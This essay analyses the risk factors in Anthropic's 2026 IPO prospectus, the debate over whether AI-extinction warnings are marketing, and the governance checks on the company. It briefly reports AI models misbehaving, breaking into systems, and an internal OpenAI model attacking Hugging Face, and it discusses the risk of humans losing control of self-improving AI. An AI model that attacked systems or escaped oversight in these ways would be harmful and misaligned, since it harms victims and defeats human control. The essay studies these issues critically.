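JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and one of its directors consider risk sections excessively long and defensive. Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* describes two remedies Atkins has suggested. One is a shared repository of common hazards, such as natural disasters, that companies could refer to rather than repeat. The other is a new safe harbour for companies that leave out the effects of widely publicised events likely to affect most businesses.

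Companies and investors disagree about this kind of safe harbour. The US Chamber of Commerce supports it, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, replied that investors most need to know how a particular company is exposed to a common risk and what it plans to do about it. Nasdaq, the exchange where Anthropic's shares trade, wants the rules to state that risk factors concern only the future. That would weaken the argument that succeeded in the Alphabet and Facebook cases, and therefore the main legal reason to write "have" instead of "could".

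The SEC's proposed reforms do not appear to have changed the rules for Anthropic's filing. JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K* notes that the SEC took comments on Regulation S-K until 13 April 2026. In May the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year and, according to RegAlert's *SEC Proposes Transformative Reforms to Help Public Companies Conduct Registered Offerings* (2026), giving newly listed companies a five-year "on-ramp". The law firm Cahill reported in *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting* that the comment periods on the pending proposals had closed without any final rules. On 1 September, Haughey (2026) predicted in *A Summary of the SEC’s Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals* that more proposals would come no earlier than October.

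The SEC changed its policy in September 2025, announcing that it would no longer hold up an offering because the company required shareholders to take disputes to private arbitration, where they usually cannot sue as a group. That could have weakened Section 11 considerably. But Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware had amended its company law a few months earlier in a way that many lawyers read as forbidding such requirements.

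### Whether investors learn anything from risk factors

Legal incentives suggest that risk sections should contain many warnings that do a company little harm and some admissions that damage it. Accounting and finance researchers have tested whether investors can find anything useful in these sections, mostly using the annual reports of companies that were already publicly traded.

John Campbell and colleagues, in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), studied the first years after the SEC made risk factors compulsory in annual reports in 2005. They found that riskier companies wrote more, and that companies gave more space to the kinds of risk they actually faced, which would be unlikely if the text were pure boilerplate. Share prices also reflected the information. This is decent evidence that investors learn something from risk factors,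 although it concerns ordinary risks such as debt and lawsuits, which investors can compare across thousands of companies.

In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured the specificity of companies' risk-factor sections. They used software to count names of people, places and organisations, dates, percentages and sums of money, and divided the total by the length of the section. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports that scored higher, and analysts were better at judging how risky those companies were.

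Anthropic's sentence on extinction scores zero by that measure because it contains no name, date, percentage or sum. The account of the password incident and the figures for computing power are far more specific. An investor who applied the lesson would skim the sentence on extinction and spend the time on those passages.

The largest effect comes from changes in wording. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared the quarterly and annual reports that US companies filed from 1995 to 2014 with each company's earlier ones. Most companies reuse last year's text, so they usually have a reason when they change it. Shares in companies that changed their reports little later outperformed shares in those that changed them a lot. For changes in the risk factors, the gap reached 1.88 percentage points a month, or more than 22% a year, which is the top of the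 paper's range of estimates. Prices hardly moved when the altered reports came out, which suggests that investors didn't notice the edits until the bad news followed.

Anthropic had no earlier annual report to compare, but it amended its prospectus twice. *Lazy Prices* suggests that the November edits about its models' misbehaviour and the acceleration of its research deserve more attention than the sentence that made the headlines. The comparison is loose because the SEC may have asked for those edits. Anthropic's first annual report, due in early 2027, will allow a better one.

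In *The Information Content of IPO Prospectuses* (2010), Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg studied the prospectuses for US share sales from 1996 to 2005. They separated language that resembled other recent prospectuses, or those of the same industry, from new language. Companies with more new content set offer prices closer to what the market then paid. Anthropic's warning about extinction was new in this sense in October 2026, but it may not stay new for long. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* treats it as a precedent. If OpenAI's lawyers borrow the wording for its share sale, investors will learn less from it.

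### Candour or calculation

The most direct accusation that Anthropic was protecting itself came two weeks before the public filing, after Reuters had described the draft. The commentator 王 (2026), writing in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), called the warnings calculated rather than candid in *“末日IPO”估值2万亿美元，Anthropic把人类风险卖给了华尔街* (roughly, "A 'doomsday IPO' at $2 trillion: Anthropic sells humanity's risk to Wall Street"). 王 argues that because Anthropic has put the danger in writing, shareholders cannot sue and regulators cannot blame the company if disaster follows. In 王's account, the founders and early investors can cash out before then and keep the gains if the bet succeeds, while all of humanity bears the losses if it fails.

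A risk warning helps Anthropic against shareholders who say that nobody told them about a danger, but only if the company did not hide facts that made the danger more serious. It gives no protection against a hospital whose records a model destroys, or against a regulator who thinks the company was reckless. They could use the filing as proof that Anthropic knew of the danger. The Lexis guide likewise calls disclosing risk factors "in itself, risky".

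State of AI described this as a dilemma before anyone outside had seen the text. If Anthropic described the danger as bluntly as its own staff did, it would give a damaging document to "every plaintiff's lawyer, short seller and hostile senator". If it played the danger down, Hubinger would be on record contradicting the prospectus. The article predicted that the lawyers would describe catastrophe as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. They largely did, though they also kept the word "existential". The wording looks carefully calculated, as 王 suspected, but with several kinds of lawsuits in mind.

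王 also assumes that a company writing to avoid lawsuits will tell investors nothing of value. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard tested a similar idea in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016). They compared companies more and less likely to face shareholder suits, before and after the SEC required risk factors in annual reports. While the disclosures were voluntary, the companies more likely to be sued listed more risks, updated the wording more and wrote more readably. Investors also learned more from their risk factors about how risky the companies were. That advantage disappeared once every company had to include a risk section. A company trying to protect itself can therefore write useful warnings, and Anthropic roughly did so in its account of its models' break-ins.

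The accusation of legal self-protection is weakest for the warning about extinction, because legal protection is useless to a company if no courts, shareholders or founders survive. The word "catastrophic" in the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks" would have given Anthropic nearly all of the protection on its own, since it covers an accident bad enough to ruin the share price but small enough for people to sue over afterwards. Anthropic's lawyers may have added "existential" because the company's leaders had already used such language in public, or because the leaders wanted it there. Critics who see the warnings as advertising suggest that the word is there to help sell the shares.

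## The argument that the warnings are marketing

Before anyone outside Anthropic had seen the filing, Cal Newport, who teaches at Georgetown University, had supplied much of the vocabulary used by critics who suspect its warnings are marketing. In articles, podcasts and interviews between April and September 2026, he attacked the way AI companies talk about danger. His explanation of why the companies talk this way changed over those months, so critics who cite him against the S-1 may be relying on one he no longer favours.

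### From Claude Mythos to "doom trolling"

In April, Anthropic announced that it would not publicly release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that a release could do severe damage, and it gave access only to a few organisations to let them repair their systems. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport thought this was exaggerated. Mythos had improved by sixteen percentage points on one measure, which he called solid incremental progress. He cited a security researcher who noted that the model's attack on the Firefox browser worked only with certain protections switched off. He also cited the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, who reported running the flaws Anthropic had highlighted through small, cheap models.

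That test was easier than the one Mythos had passed, because someone had already located the flaws. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) took the announcement seriously enough to argue that society should not leave such a technology to its creators' judgment. By September an internal OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face itself, an incident that editors of the news site TechCrunch mentioned in a discussion reported by 凤凰网. Newport's April argument now looks like a poor estimate of what these models can do. It is also weak evidence of motive, since people can exaggerate a danger they believe in.

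In *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?*, his podcast of 7 May, Newport (2026) discussed AI companies' motives for warning about their own products. He asked listeners to imagine the head of Pfizer promoting a psoriasis pill while worrying aloud that it would turn patients into zombies. The usual explanation is that AI companies issue such warnings to attract investment. Newport called that "partly true" and pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had reached a trillion dollars after the Mythos announcement.

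But Newport thought the deeper cause was cultural. Many leaders of AI companies came out of a movement, strongest among engineers around San Francisco, that assessed threats to human survival by multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. By this measure, a 10% chance of killing eight billion people is as bad as the certain death of 800 million. Newport accepted the mathematics but objected that when ChatGPT appeared, people who had spent years studying a remote possibility became convinced it had arrived. "I don't think they were playing 4D chess," he said of the chief executives, who in his view kept talking the way everyone they knew was talking.

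Newport also thought the warnings were about to stop, because companies preparing to sell shares had to spend time with bankers from outside that culture, the public was turning against AI, and journalists had become more sceptical. He was only half right. A month later Anthropic published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, about the possibility of AI developing its own successors and humans losing control of them. But the S-1's guarded language on extinction, which Mowshowitz complained about, is roughly what the bankers Newport described would have wanted.

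The June report provoked his best-known piece, a New York Times essay of 17 June. Newport, in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, compared Anthropic to a Ford that feared its F-150 trucks might burst into flames but said car technology was too important to slow down. He called this way of talking "doom trolling" and judged it morally indefensible. He was also suspicious of Mythos. Anthropic had just released a version with guardrails, and he saw no clear reason why it could not have added them in April. (One possible reason is that the organisations with early access needed time to fix the flaws.)

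By 9 September, just after Coxon resigned, Newport had a more specific target. He wrote that the danger came from programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and carry it out, sometimes for days, with hacking tools and few checks. He doubted that such systems could become superintelligent but expected them to do serious harm. He argued that companies could stop building them with almost no loss of projected revenue. His best guess was that they carried on because of what he called, borrowing from the writer Adam Becker, a "technological salvation ideology", in which superintelligent AI will either heal the world or destroy it.

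The claim about revenue is hard to reconcile with the later prospectus. If Mowshowitz is right that the business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic needs agents that can work for long periods with little supervision.

### How the charge reached the filing

"Doom marketing" is a looser phrase than "doom trolling", and when it spread in June it was often about jobs. The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026) names Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as one of the critics. Huang called the idea that AI would wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous" and said that executives who made such claims had a "God complex". Amodei replied in a Bloomberg interview that he always discussed remedies as well, and that three-second clips on social media made his warnings look like a marketing stunt. His answer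 dealt with unemployment but did not address the charge about extinction.

Huang also complained that the warnings made it harder for the industry to hire, but Newport lists recruitment as one possible motive for them, since many of the best engineers in San Francisco share the fear. Both could be right about different recruits, but their disagreement shows how easily critics can attribute opposite commercial effects to the same warnings.

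None of Newport's texts is about the S-1. Other writers applied the argument to it, most of them in their own terms. In October, after Reuters' account of the draft but before the public filing, Serazio (2026) wrote in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings could be "both alarmist and advertising". Heaven's "narrative capture" and 王's account of a calculated "doomsday IPO" are similar ideas. The day after the filing, Carpenter (2026), in *AI’s exciting investment opportunity*, mocked the risk section as "a virtual novella" and offered readers the apocalypse as an investment.

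The charge of marketing seems harder to apply to a prospectus than to a company report. Anthropic chose to publish *When AI Builds Itself*, whereas *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026) attributes the warning in the prospectus simply to securities law. The parts of the S-1 that most resemble advertising are optimistic. In *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, Garfinkle (2026) quotes its promise of an "age of miracles", with benefits ranging from shorter queues at the licensing office to a possible cure for cancer. Garfinkle compares the document to a Rorschach test, which makes sense because a reader who expects salesmanship will find plenty, though less of it in the risk factors.

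### Stop building or stop warning

Newport's June essay contains an argument that does not depend on knowing anyone's motives. It goes roughly like this:

1. An AI company either believes that its systems have a nontrivial chance of causing enormous harm, or it does not.
2. If it believes this, it must immediately stop any work that could bring the harm closer and use all its resources to make other companies stop.
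3. If it does not believe this, it is frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders, and it must stop issuing the warnings.
4. A company that keeps both building and warning is therefore in the wrong, whatever it believes.

Anthropic's staff may disagree about the danger, but "nontrivial" is a low threshold, and Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates are both well above it. If Amodei and Hubinger mean what they say, the demand to stop applies to Anthropic.

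The usual reply is that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful companies. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if Anthropic closes. If staying open would cut that to 15%, through its research and example, closing makes everyone less safe, even though the company is building something with a 15% chance of ending in disaster. If its competition instead makes everyone hurry, and the chance rises to 25%, Newport is right that it should stop. Amodei is betting that Anthropic lowers the risk. In an October exchange on X, according to Newsroom America, he described the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a responsible developer at the frontier raises standards for the rest.

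Newport answers that managing rivalry with China is a job for governments. He points to the American biotech industry of the 1990s, which he says lobbied for limits on genetic engineering instead of hurrying to clone humans before China could. He also argues that the possibility of someone else doing wrong doesn't give anyone the right to do something similar. In an interview on 26 June, published as PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he added that no accepted principle of product safety lets a company sell something harmful because another country is selling it too.

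Newport's biotech comparison is weaker than it seems, because human cloning had few customers, so companies gave up little by renouncing it. He also concedes that Amodei has called for regulation, which narrows the disagreement to whether a company may keep building AI while it lobbies for regulation.

Newport's moral principle works well for pollution, where a second factory's waste adds to the first's. But extinction can happen only once, and the total probability is what matters to everyone alive. A consequentialist could accept all of Newport's facts and still think Anthropic should continue, so his claim that "every reasonable ethical system" demands that it stop is wrong.

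But the reply about rivals has been used before, with poor results. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), an essay by Richard Seymour, recalls that fear of what AI might do was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 to compete with DeepMind. Anthropic's founders repeated the pattern when they left OpenAI. Each new entrant could claim to be safer than the last, and three companies ended up racing each other. Anyone who relies on the argument should give outsiders some evidence that their participation lowers the risk. That evidence is hard to supply when, as Hubinger admits, Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

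Newport's other demand, that a company should stop making warnings it doesn't believe, is right. It is harder to defend when people extend it to companies that do believe their warnings but will not stop building. A reader commenting on Newport's blog post *Dear AI Companies* compared such companies with the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew the risks of their products and went to great lengths to conceal them. If Anthropic is going to build the technology anyway, the public is better off hearing what its staff fear.

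The Ford example supports the same conclusion. US carmakers that find a safety defect must report it to the regulator within days and recall the vehicles. In 2018 Ford recalled about two million F-150s because a part of the seat belts could start fires. People did not find the announcement strange. Selling the trucks unrepaired would have been outrageous, and doing so without telling customers would have been even worse.

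Anthropic could not really have left the risks out of its S-1, because the omission would have invited lawsuits. Newport's argument can be used to condemn the company for building the technology it describes there, but it doesn't show how the company could sell shares without mentioning the risks.

### Insincere, profitable or harmful

People who call the warnings marketing may mean that Anthropic does not believe them, that it believes them and profits anyway, or that the warnings do harm regardless of what anyone believes. Newport has suggested all three at some point, though he has never committed to the charge of insincerity.

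| Newport in 2026 | Do the companies believe the warnings? | Do the warnings pay? |
|---|---|---|
| May podcast | Mostly; it is how their subculture talks | Partly, by attracting investment |
| June essay | Left open; either answer condemns them | Possibly, through share sales, recruitment or regulation |
| June interview | Mostly; culture matters more than other motives | Partly, for the same reasons |
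| September post | Probably; an ideology drives them | The companies act "outside market interest" |

He comes closest to calling the warnings marketing in the June essay, which is his most widely read. By September he had nearly the opposite complaint. He thought the companies were dangerous because they were true believers who ignored their commercial interests.

There is good evidence that the warnings are sincere. Seymour, who despises them, does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith, and notes that people in technology have said such things for years. When Elon Musk was an early backer of OpenAI, he was already saying that AI was a worse threat than climate change, which would not kill everyone. These beliefs are older than Anthropic, so its share sale cannot explain them.

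The claim that the warnings are sincere but profitable is more plausible. Seymour uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that investors have paid for the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end history. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He says the warnings help the sale "intentional or not". In the TechCrunch discussion, Kirsten Korosec likewise called them a display of capability, though not necessarily a planned one.

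This version of the charge is easy to defend because a warning can raise a share price whether or not it is true. Anthropic also could not easily escape the charge by leaving extinction out of the prospectus, since critics could read the omission as an attempt to hide the danger from buyers. Korosec's colleague Sean O'Kane pointed out a difficulty for the charge, which is that the summer's incidents looked like the work of companies that had not fully understood what their models would do, not like polished promotion.

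Newport has argued most consistently that the warnings do harm. He told PBS that he receives messages from people made miserable by years of such talk, and in the essay he wrote that the damage to mental health had "arguably outweighed" the benefits of AI so far. He cites no study, and the comparison is almost certainly too strong. Whether the warnings are true also matters, because an accurate hurricane forecast frightens people too. Anthony Ha, another TechCrunch editor, raised a different concern, that talk of extinction can draw attention away from jobs and the energy that data centres use. That could happen even if every warning were accurate.

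### "Safety-focused positioning"

The best textual evidence for the marketing charge is Anthropic's statement in the S-1 that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract business customers. "Positioning" is a marketing term for the place a brand occupies in buyers' minds, and Marcus Schuler at Implicator reads the remark as branding.

Schuler also borrows the idea of the "disclaimer" from sociology. John Hewitt and Randall Stokes described it in 1975 as something people say to head off the bad impression they expect their next words or actions to make. The standard example is "I'm not prejudiced, but...", where the speaker shows that he knows how the remark will sound and then makes it anyway. On this reading, Anthropic's warning about extinction is the opening clause, and its plan to build more powerful AI is what follows the "but".

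The idea explains how a warning can protect a reputation even when it is sincere and deceives no one. People who say "I may be wrong, but" often do think they may be wrong. A disclaimer works best when the audience lets the matter drop, but Anthropic's warning became the most reported sentence in the filing.

A prospectus also has to describe how a company competes. If customers prefer Anthropic for its reputation for safety, investors would want to know, and the lawyers would want it in the document. Volvo has advertised the safety of its cars for decades, and this isn't usually taken as a sign that its engineers are indifferent to crashes. The filing also lists Anthropic's reputation for safety among its risks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the filing warns the company's stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political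 backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

It is also unclear whether the phrase refers to extinction. A bank that wants a safe model probably wants one that keeps customers' data private and does not delete its records. A reputation for such care is worth money, and Anthropic plainly cultivates one. On the cover of the S-1, it calls its legal structure "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. But Mowshowitz found that the company downplays its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which it would presumably emphasize if it were using the prospectus mainly to advertise its principles.

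The remark therefore shows that Anthropic knows its reputation for safety has commercial value, but it would take more evidence to show that frightening people does too.

### Whether fear sells

Fear seems to be poor marketing to the general public. Newport cites a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 in which a majority of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good, up sharply from the year before. Serazio cites a Pew survey from June and calls AI "deeply unpopular". Polls cannot isolate the effect of the warnings, because people also dislike AI for other reasons, such as jobs and electricity bills. But a company trying to make the public like its product would have reason to change its message. Newport likewise sees the damage as a sign that the talk was never a clever plan.

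Most AI advertising avoids the subject of risk. Serazio studied more than seventy recent commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. The commercials show AI organising book clubs and helping with eulogies.

Anthropic is a partial exception. In July it ran a commercial about asking the "hard questions" of AI. According to Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, the commercial implied that the technology could kill everyone. It is better evidence for critics of the S-1 than the risk factors are, because it is an advertisement that no regulator required. Even so, it promotes Anthropic as the company willing to raise the question, and fear helps the company mainly by giving people a reason to want someone trustworthy in charge. Garfinkle found that Anthropic spent over $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026, so it has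 the money to test which messages work.

There is better evidence of what business customers want. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, according to data from Ramp, which issues company payment cards. The timing is little evidence that the Mythos announcement, made the same month, attracted those customers. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) credits Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which it says had 54% of the business market for AI coding and was deeply integrated into customers' systems.

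When these customers complain, they complain about cost. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, described the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models as "existential". This suggests that customers buy Claude chiefly because it works, though a reputation for care may also help, particularly in regulated industries.

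The marketing theory is most plausible if the warnings are aimed at investors. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) asked analysts about the warnings in the week of Coxon's resignation. Naveen Sarma of S&P said that investors did not ask whether a company might end civilisation. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger, if anything, helped the companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He said the publicity was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow".

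Singh's mechanism makes sense for warnings about hacking, because a bank has good reason to pay for a model that can find the flaws in its software before an attacker does. The mechanism doesn't explain warnings about extinction, since a subscription to Claude would not protect the bank from that. The warnings that could plausibly increase sales concern smaller, more immediate dangers, and critics rarely call those warnings doom marketing.

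Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some other investors feared the talk would encourage the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting everyone else's. Mark Malek of the brokerage Siebert worried more about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that wiped out much of the market value of the security company CrowdStrike.

The sale is weak evidence for this argument, because nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for if the prospectus had not used the word "existential". Direct Message News notes that investors put in $81.3 billion despite the warning and that the shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. But those investors were also buying a company whose revenue, by Mowshowitz's account, had grown 45% in three months to $16.8 billion.

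After the sale, Heffernan (2026), in *Is the Anthropic IPO Really the Last Act of a Desperate Class?*, quoted an old line of Amodei's against him. In 2024 Amodei had written that it was "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", Wall Street slang for promoting what you own. Heffernan thinks he is now "maybe screaming it". But in the original essay Amodei was explaining why he had said so much about AI's risks and so little about its benefits. He assumed that praising the technology was the sales pitch. Critics now say the warnings are a sales pitch, and the money at stake has made it more natural to ask whether they are.

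### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has suggested more specific motives, namely product liability and "regulatory capture".

Under American product liability law, people injured by a product can sue its maker, often for failing to warn of a danger it knew about. A company worried about such suits has a reason to warn early and often. But warning would be a risky way for Anthropic to escape liability, because a warning helps mostly against customers who could have heeded it, and other victims could use it as evidence against the company. Newport, a critic of the warnings, expects them to hurt AI companies in court. He cites a March verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for harm from their social media platforms, and a German ruling that made the operators of language models responsible for the text the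 models produce.

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks suspects that frightening talk will produce expensive rules that Anthropic can afford and smaller competitors cannot. Large companies do cope better with paperwork, so the incentive is real. Anthropic has also given people reason to wonder about its motives. In October someone leaked draft legislation that Anthropic had circulated privately to members of Congress, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that itself campaigns for regulation, publicly asked why anyone should trust the company.

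So far, though, the warnings have brought Anthropic much unwelcome attention from the government. In June, after months of hearing how dangerous Mythos was, the Trump administration put the company's newly released models on an export-control list, and Anthropic had to temporarily disable access to them. Newport thought officials might have felt duped. Anthropic seems to expect more restrictions, since it warns of "disproportionate regulatory action." Sacks has interests here too, because venture capitalists fund the small companies that new rules might burden.

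A self-interested company can also be right about a rule. Newport repeats Sacks's suspicion in the June essay, yet a few paragraphs later he asks the government to make its voluntary safety assessments of new models mandatory and to "call the bluff" of any company that boasts of its products' destructive power. That test would work whether or not Anthropic was sincere, because the company would no longer decide what consequences its warnings should have for it.

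## The argument that nothing holds the company to its caution

Newport wanted the government to test the companies' warnings because, for now, the companies mostly decide for themselves what to do about them. Marcus Schuler made a similar complaint about the S-1 in an Implicator opinion piece on 26 October, the day of the filing. He called the warnings branding and also objected that Anthropic could publish them and carry on as before.

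### Schuler's argument

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A company's warning about its own product is meaningful only if the company is bound to act on it.
2. The company is bound only if someone can force it to stop, or penalise it for carrying on, when the danger grows.
3. Nothing in the filing does either.
4. The promises that accompany the filing are "voluntary, revocable", so they do not fill the gap.
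5. The warning is therefore not meaningful.

Schuler names three things that would change his mind: a covenant (a binding term in a contract) with a penalty for breaking it, a trigger that would oblige the board to act when a stated danger appeared, and pledges from the founders that bind their voting power.

The first premise depends on reading a warning as a kind of promise, which is questionable. The third premise is mostly right about the filing, but Delaware and California law impose more obligations on Anthropic than Schuler accounts for.

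### The founders' pledges

The words "voluntary, revocable" describe the seven co-founders' promises to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. Those promises don't govern how the company trains or releases its models, so a founder could keep the pledge in full and still release a reckless model.

The founders' ability to withdraw their pledges is at most indirect evidence about the warnings. Each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. At the offer price of $83, those shares are worth nearly $20 billion. A founder who gives away 80% keeps about $4 billion and has less to gain personally from racing ahead. That is a reason to trust the founder's judgement, and it is weaker if the founder can take the pledge back. But it would not be a strong reason even if the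 pledge were binding, because $4 billion is still a lot of money and people also race for other reasons. The staff Coxon described, for example, felt they had to be first because they distrusted their rivals.

Making the pledges irrevocable would not weaken the founders' control, which hardly depends on how many shares they own. Lichtenberg reports that a co-founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. Donating shares also does not always transfer their votes. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. Schuler is therefore right to ask for pledges that bind voting power, but his complaint that the existing ones are revocable has little bearing on safety.

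### What Delaware law requires

Anthropic's directors must balance profit against the public benefit, a legal duty that directors of ordinary companies lack. Delaware law does not specify how much weight each should get.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. Under the statute, directors owe the general public no duty on account of the public benefit, so someone without shares cannot use the statute to challenge the release of a dangerous model.

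To sue, shareholders must also hold enough stock, individually or as a group. SoftwareSeni, a company blog, gives the threshold as 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, and the law applies whichever is less for a company listed on a national exchange. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, so 241 people with 100 shares each could sue together. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, about 20,600 shares would have been enough.

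The share sale made this much easier. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Before the listing, only the 2% test applied, and at the offer price 2% of the company would have been worth about $28 billion, or 14,000 times the present threshold.

A shareholder lawsuit would be hard to win. Suppose the safety team asks for three more months of testing, and the board reads the team's report, hears from the sales staff and releases the model at once. The law would protect the directors if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that some person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A judge would not ask whether they had struck the right balance. Owning Anthropic shares does not in itself count as a conflict. Even directors who fail this test will usually owe no damages,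 so shareholders can realistically hope only for a court order.

The warnings matter a little, because directors who signed a prospectus describing catastrophic danger would find it hard to argue later that they had no reason to investigate it. But a board that investigated and went ahead anyway would probably win in court.

The law is more useful to directors who want to be cautious. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written before the IPO, explains that the public benefit form "allows" a board to pursue profit and public benefit at once. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. The offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had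 thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. Anthropic's directors can likewise defend an expensive delay in court, though the statute doesn't require them to choose one.

Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic also has wide leeway to decide how to measure its own success. Delaware requires a report to shareholders at least every two years but does not require an outside audit. Anthropic goes further by promising to publish a report every year and by including comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust in its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), but the report is still a self-assessment. Anthropic also comes close to conceding that voluntary caution is not enough, since one of the report's five goals is for AI safety to become "a universal practice backstopped by law".

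### Who can overrule whom

The Long-Term Benefit Trust looks like a stronger check than a lawsuit because its trustees can replace directors without going to court, but their power is often overstated. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust has four of the seven board seats and can stop company decisions.

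Ortutay describes a more limited arrangement, in which the trust elects three directors outright. Shareholders elect another three, and the Founder LLC's 50.1% decides that vote. The trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders are likely to control that committee.

Stock exchange rules usually require independent directors on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Nasdaq exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects a majority of its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee, where she can help limit the trust's power.

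Suppose the trustees want to hold back a model that Dario Amodei wants to release. They cannot order him to wait, because the trust, as Gadinis notes, "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors or the management". They can replace their three directors with people who favour a delay. If the three directors elected by the founders' vote oppose the delay, the decision falls to the seventh director, whom the trust cannot replace on its own. If the seventh sides with the trust, the board can overrule Amodei or dismiss him.

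Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can still overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic is giving employees other than the co-founders a special class of shares that can vote only on certain matters, presumably including whether to overrule the trust.

Employees can help reverse a board's decision, as they did at OpenAI. Its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he returned within days, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety. Anthropic's employees might be more sympathetic to a board that wanted to slow down, since many fear the technology. But many also own shares, which could lose value during a long pause.

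Ordinary shareholders have little influence. Anthropic tells buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Issuing more shares cannot dilute the Founder LLC's 50.1%. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the LLC splits its votes in the same proportions as public shareholders. The special voting power ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Even then, according to KSL, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all the directors they elect in one election.

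| Decision | Who makes it | Who can block or reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Three board seats | The trust | Founders and employees together, if they overrule the trust |
| Three other board seats | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the vote held by the Founder LLC | No other shareholders while the founders' special vote lasts |
| The seventh seat | The trust nominates | The nominating committee |
| Whether a risk assessment is adequate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, by overruling or replacing them |
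| Going ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks | The board and the trust must both approve | Either of them |

Much also depends on who the trustees are. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas law school, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders had helped choose the first trustees. Four of the five seats are filled, by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and none of the four is known chiefly for work on AI safety.

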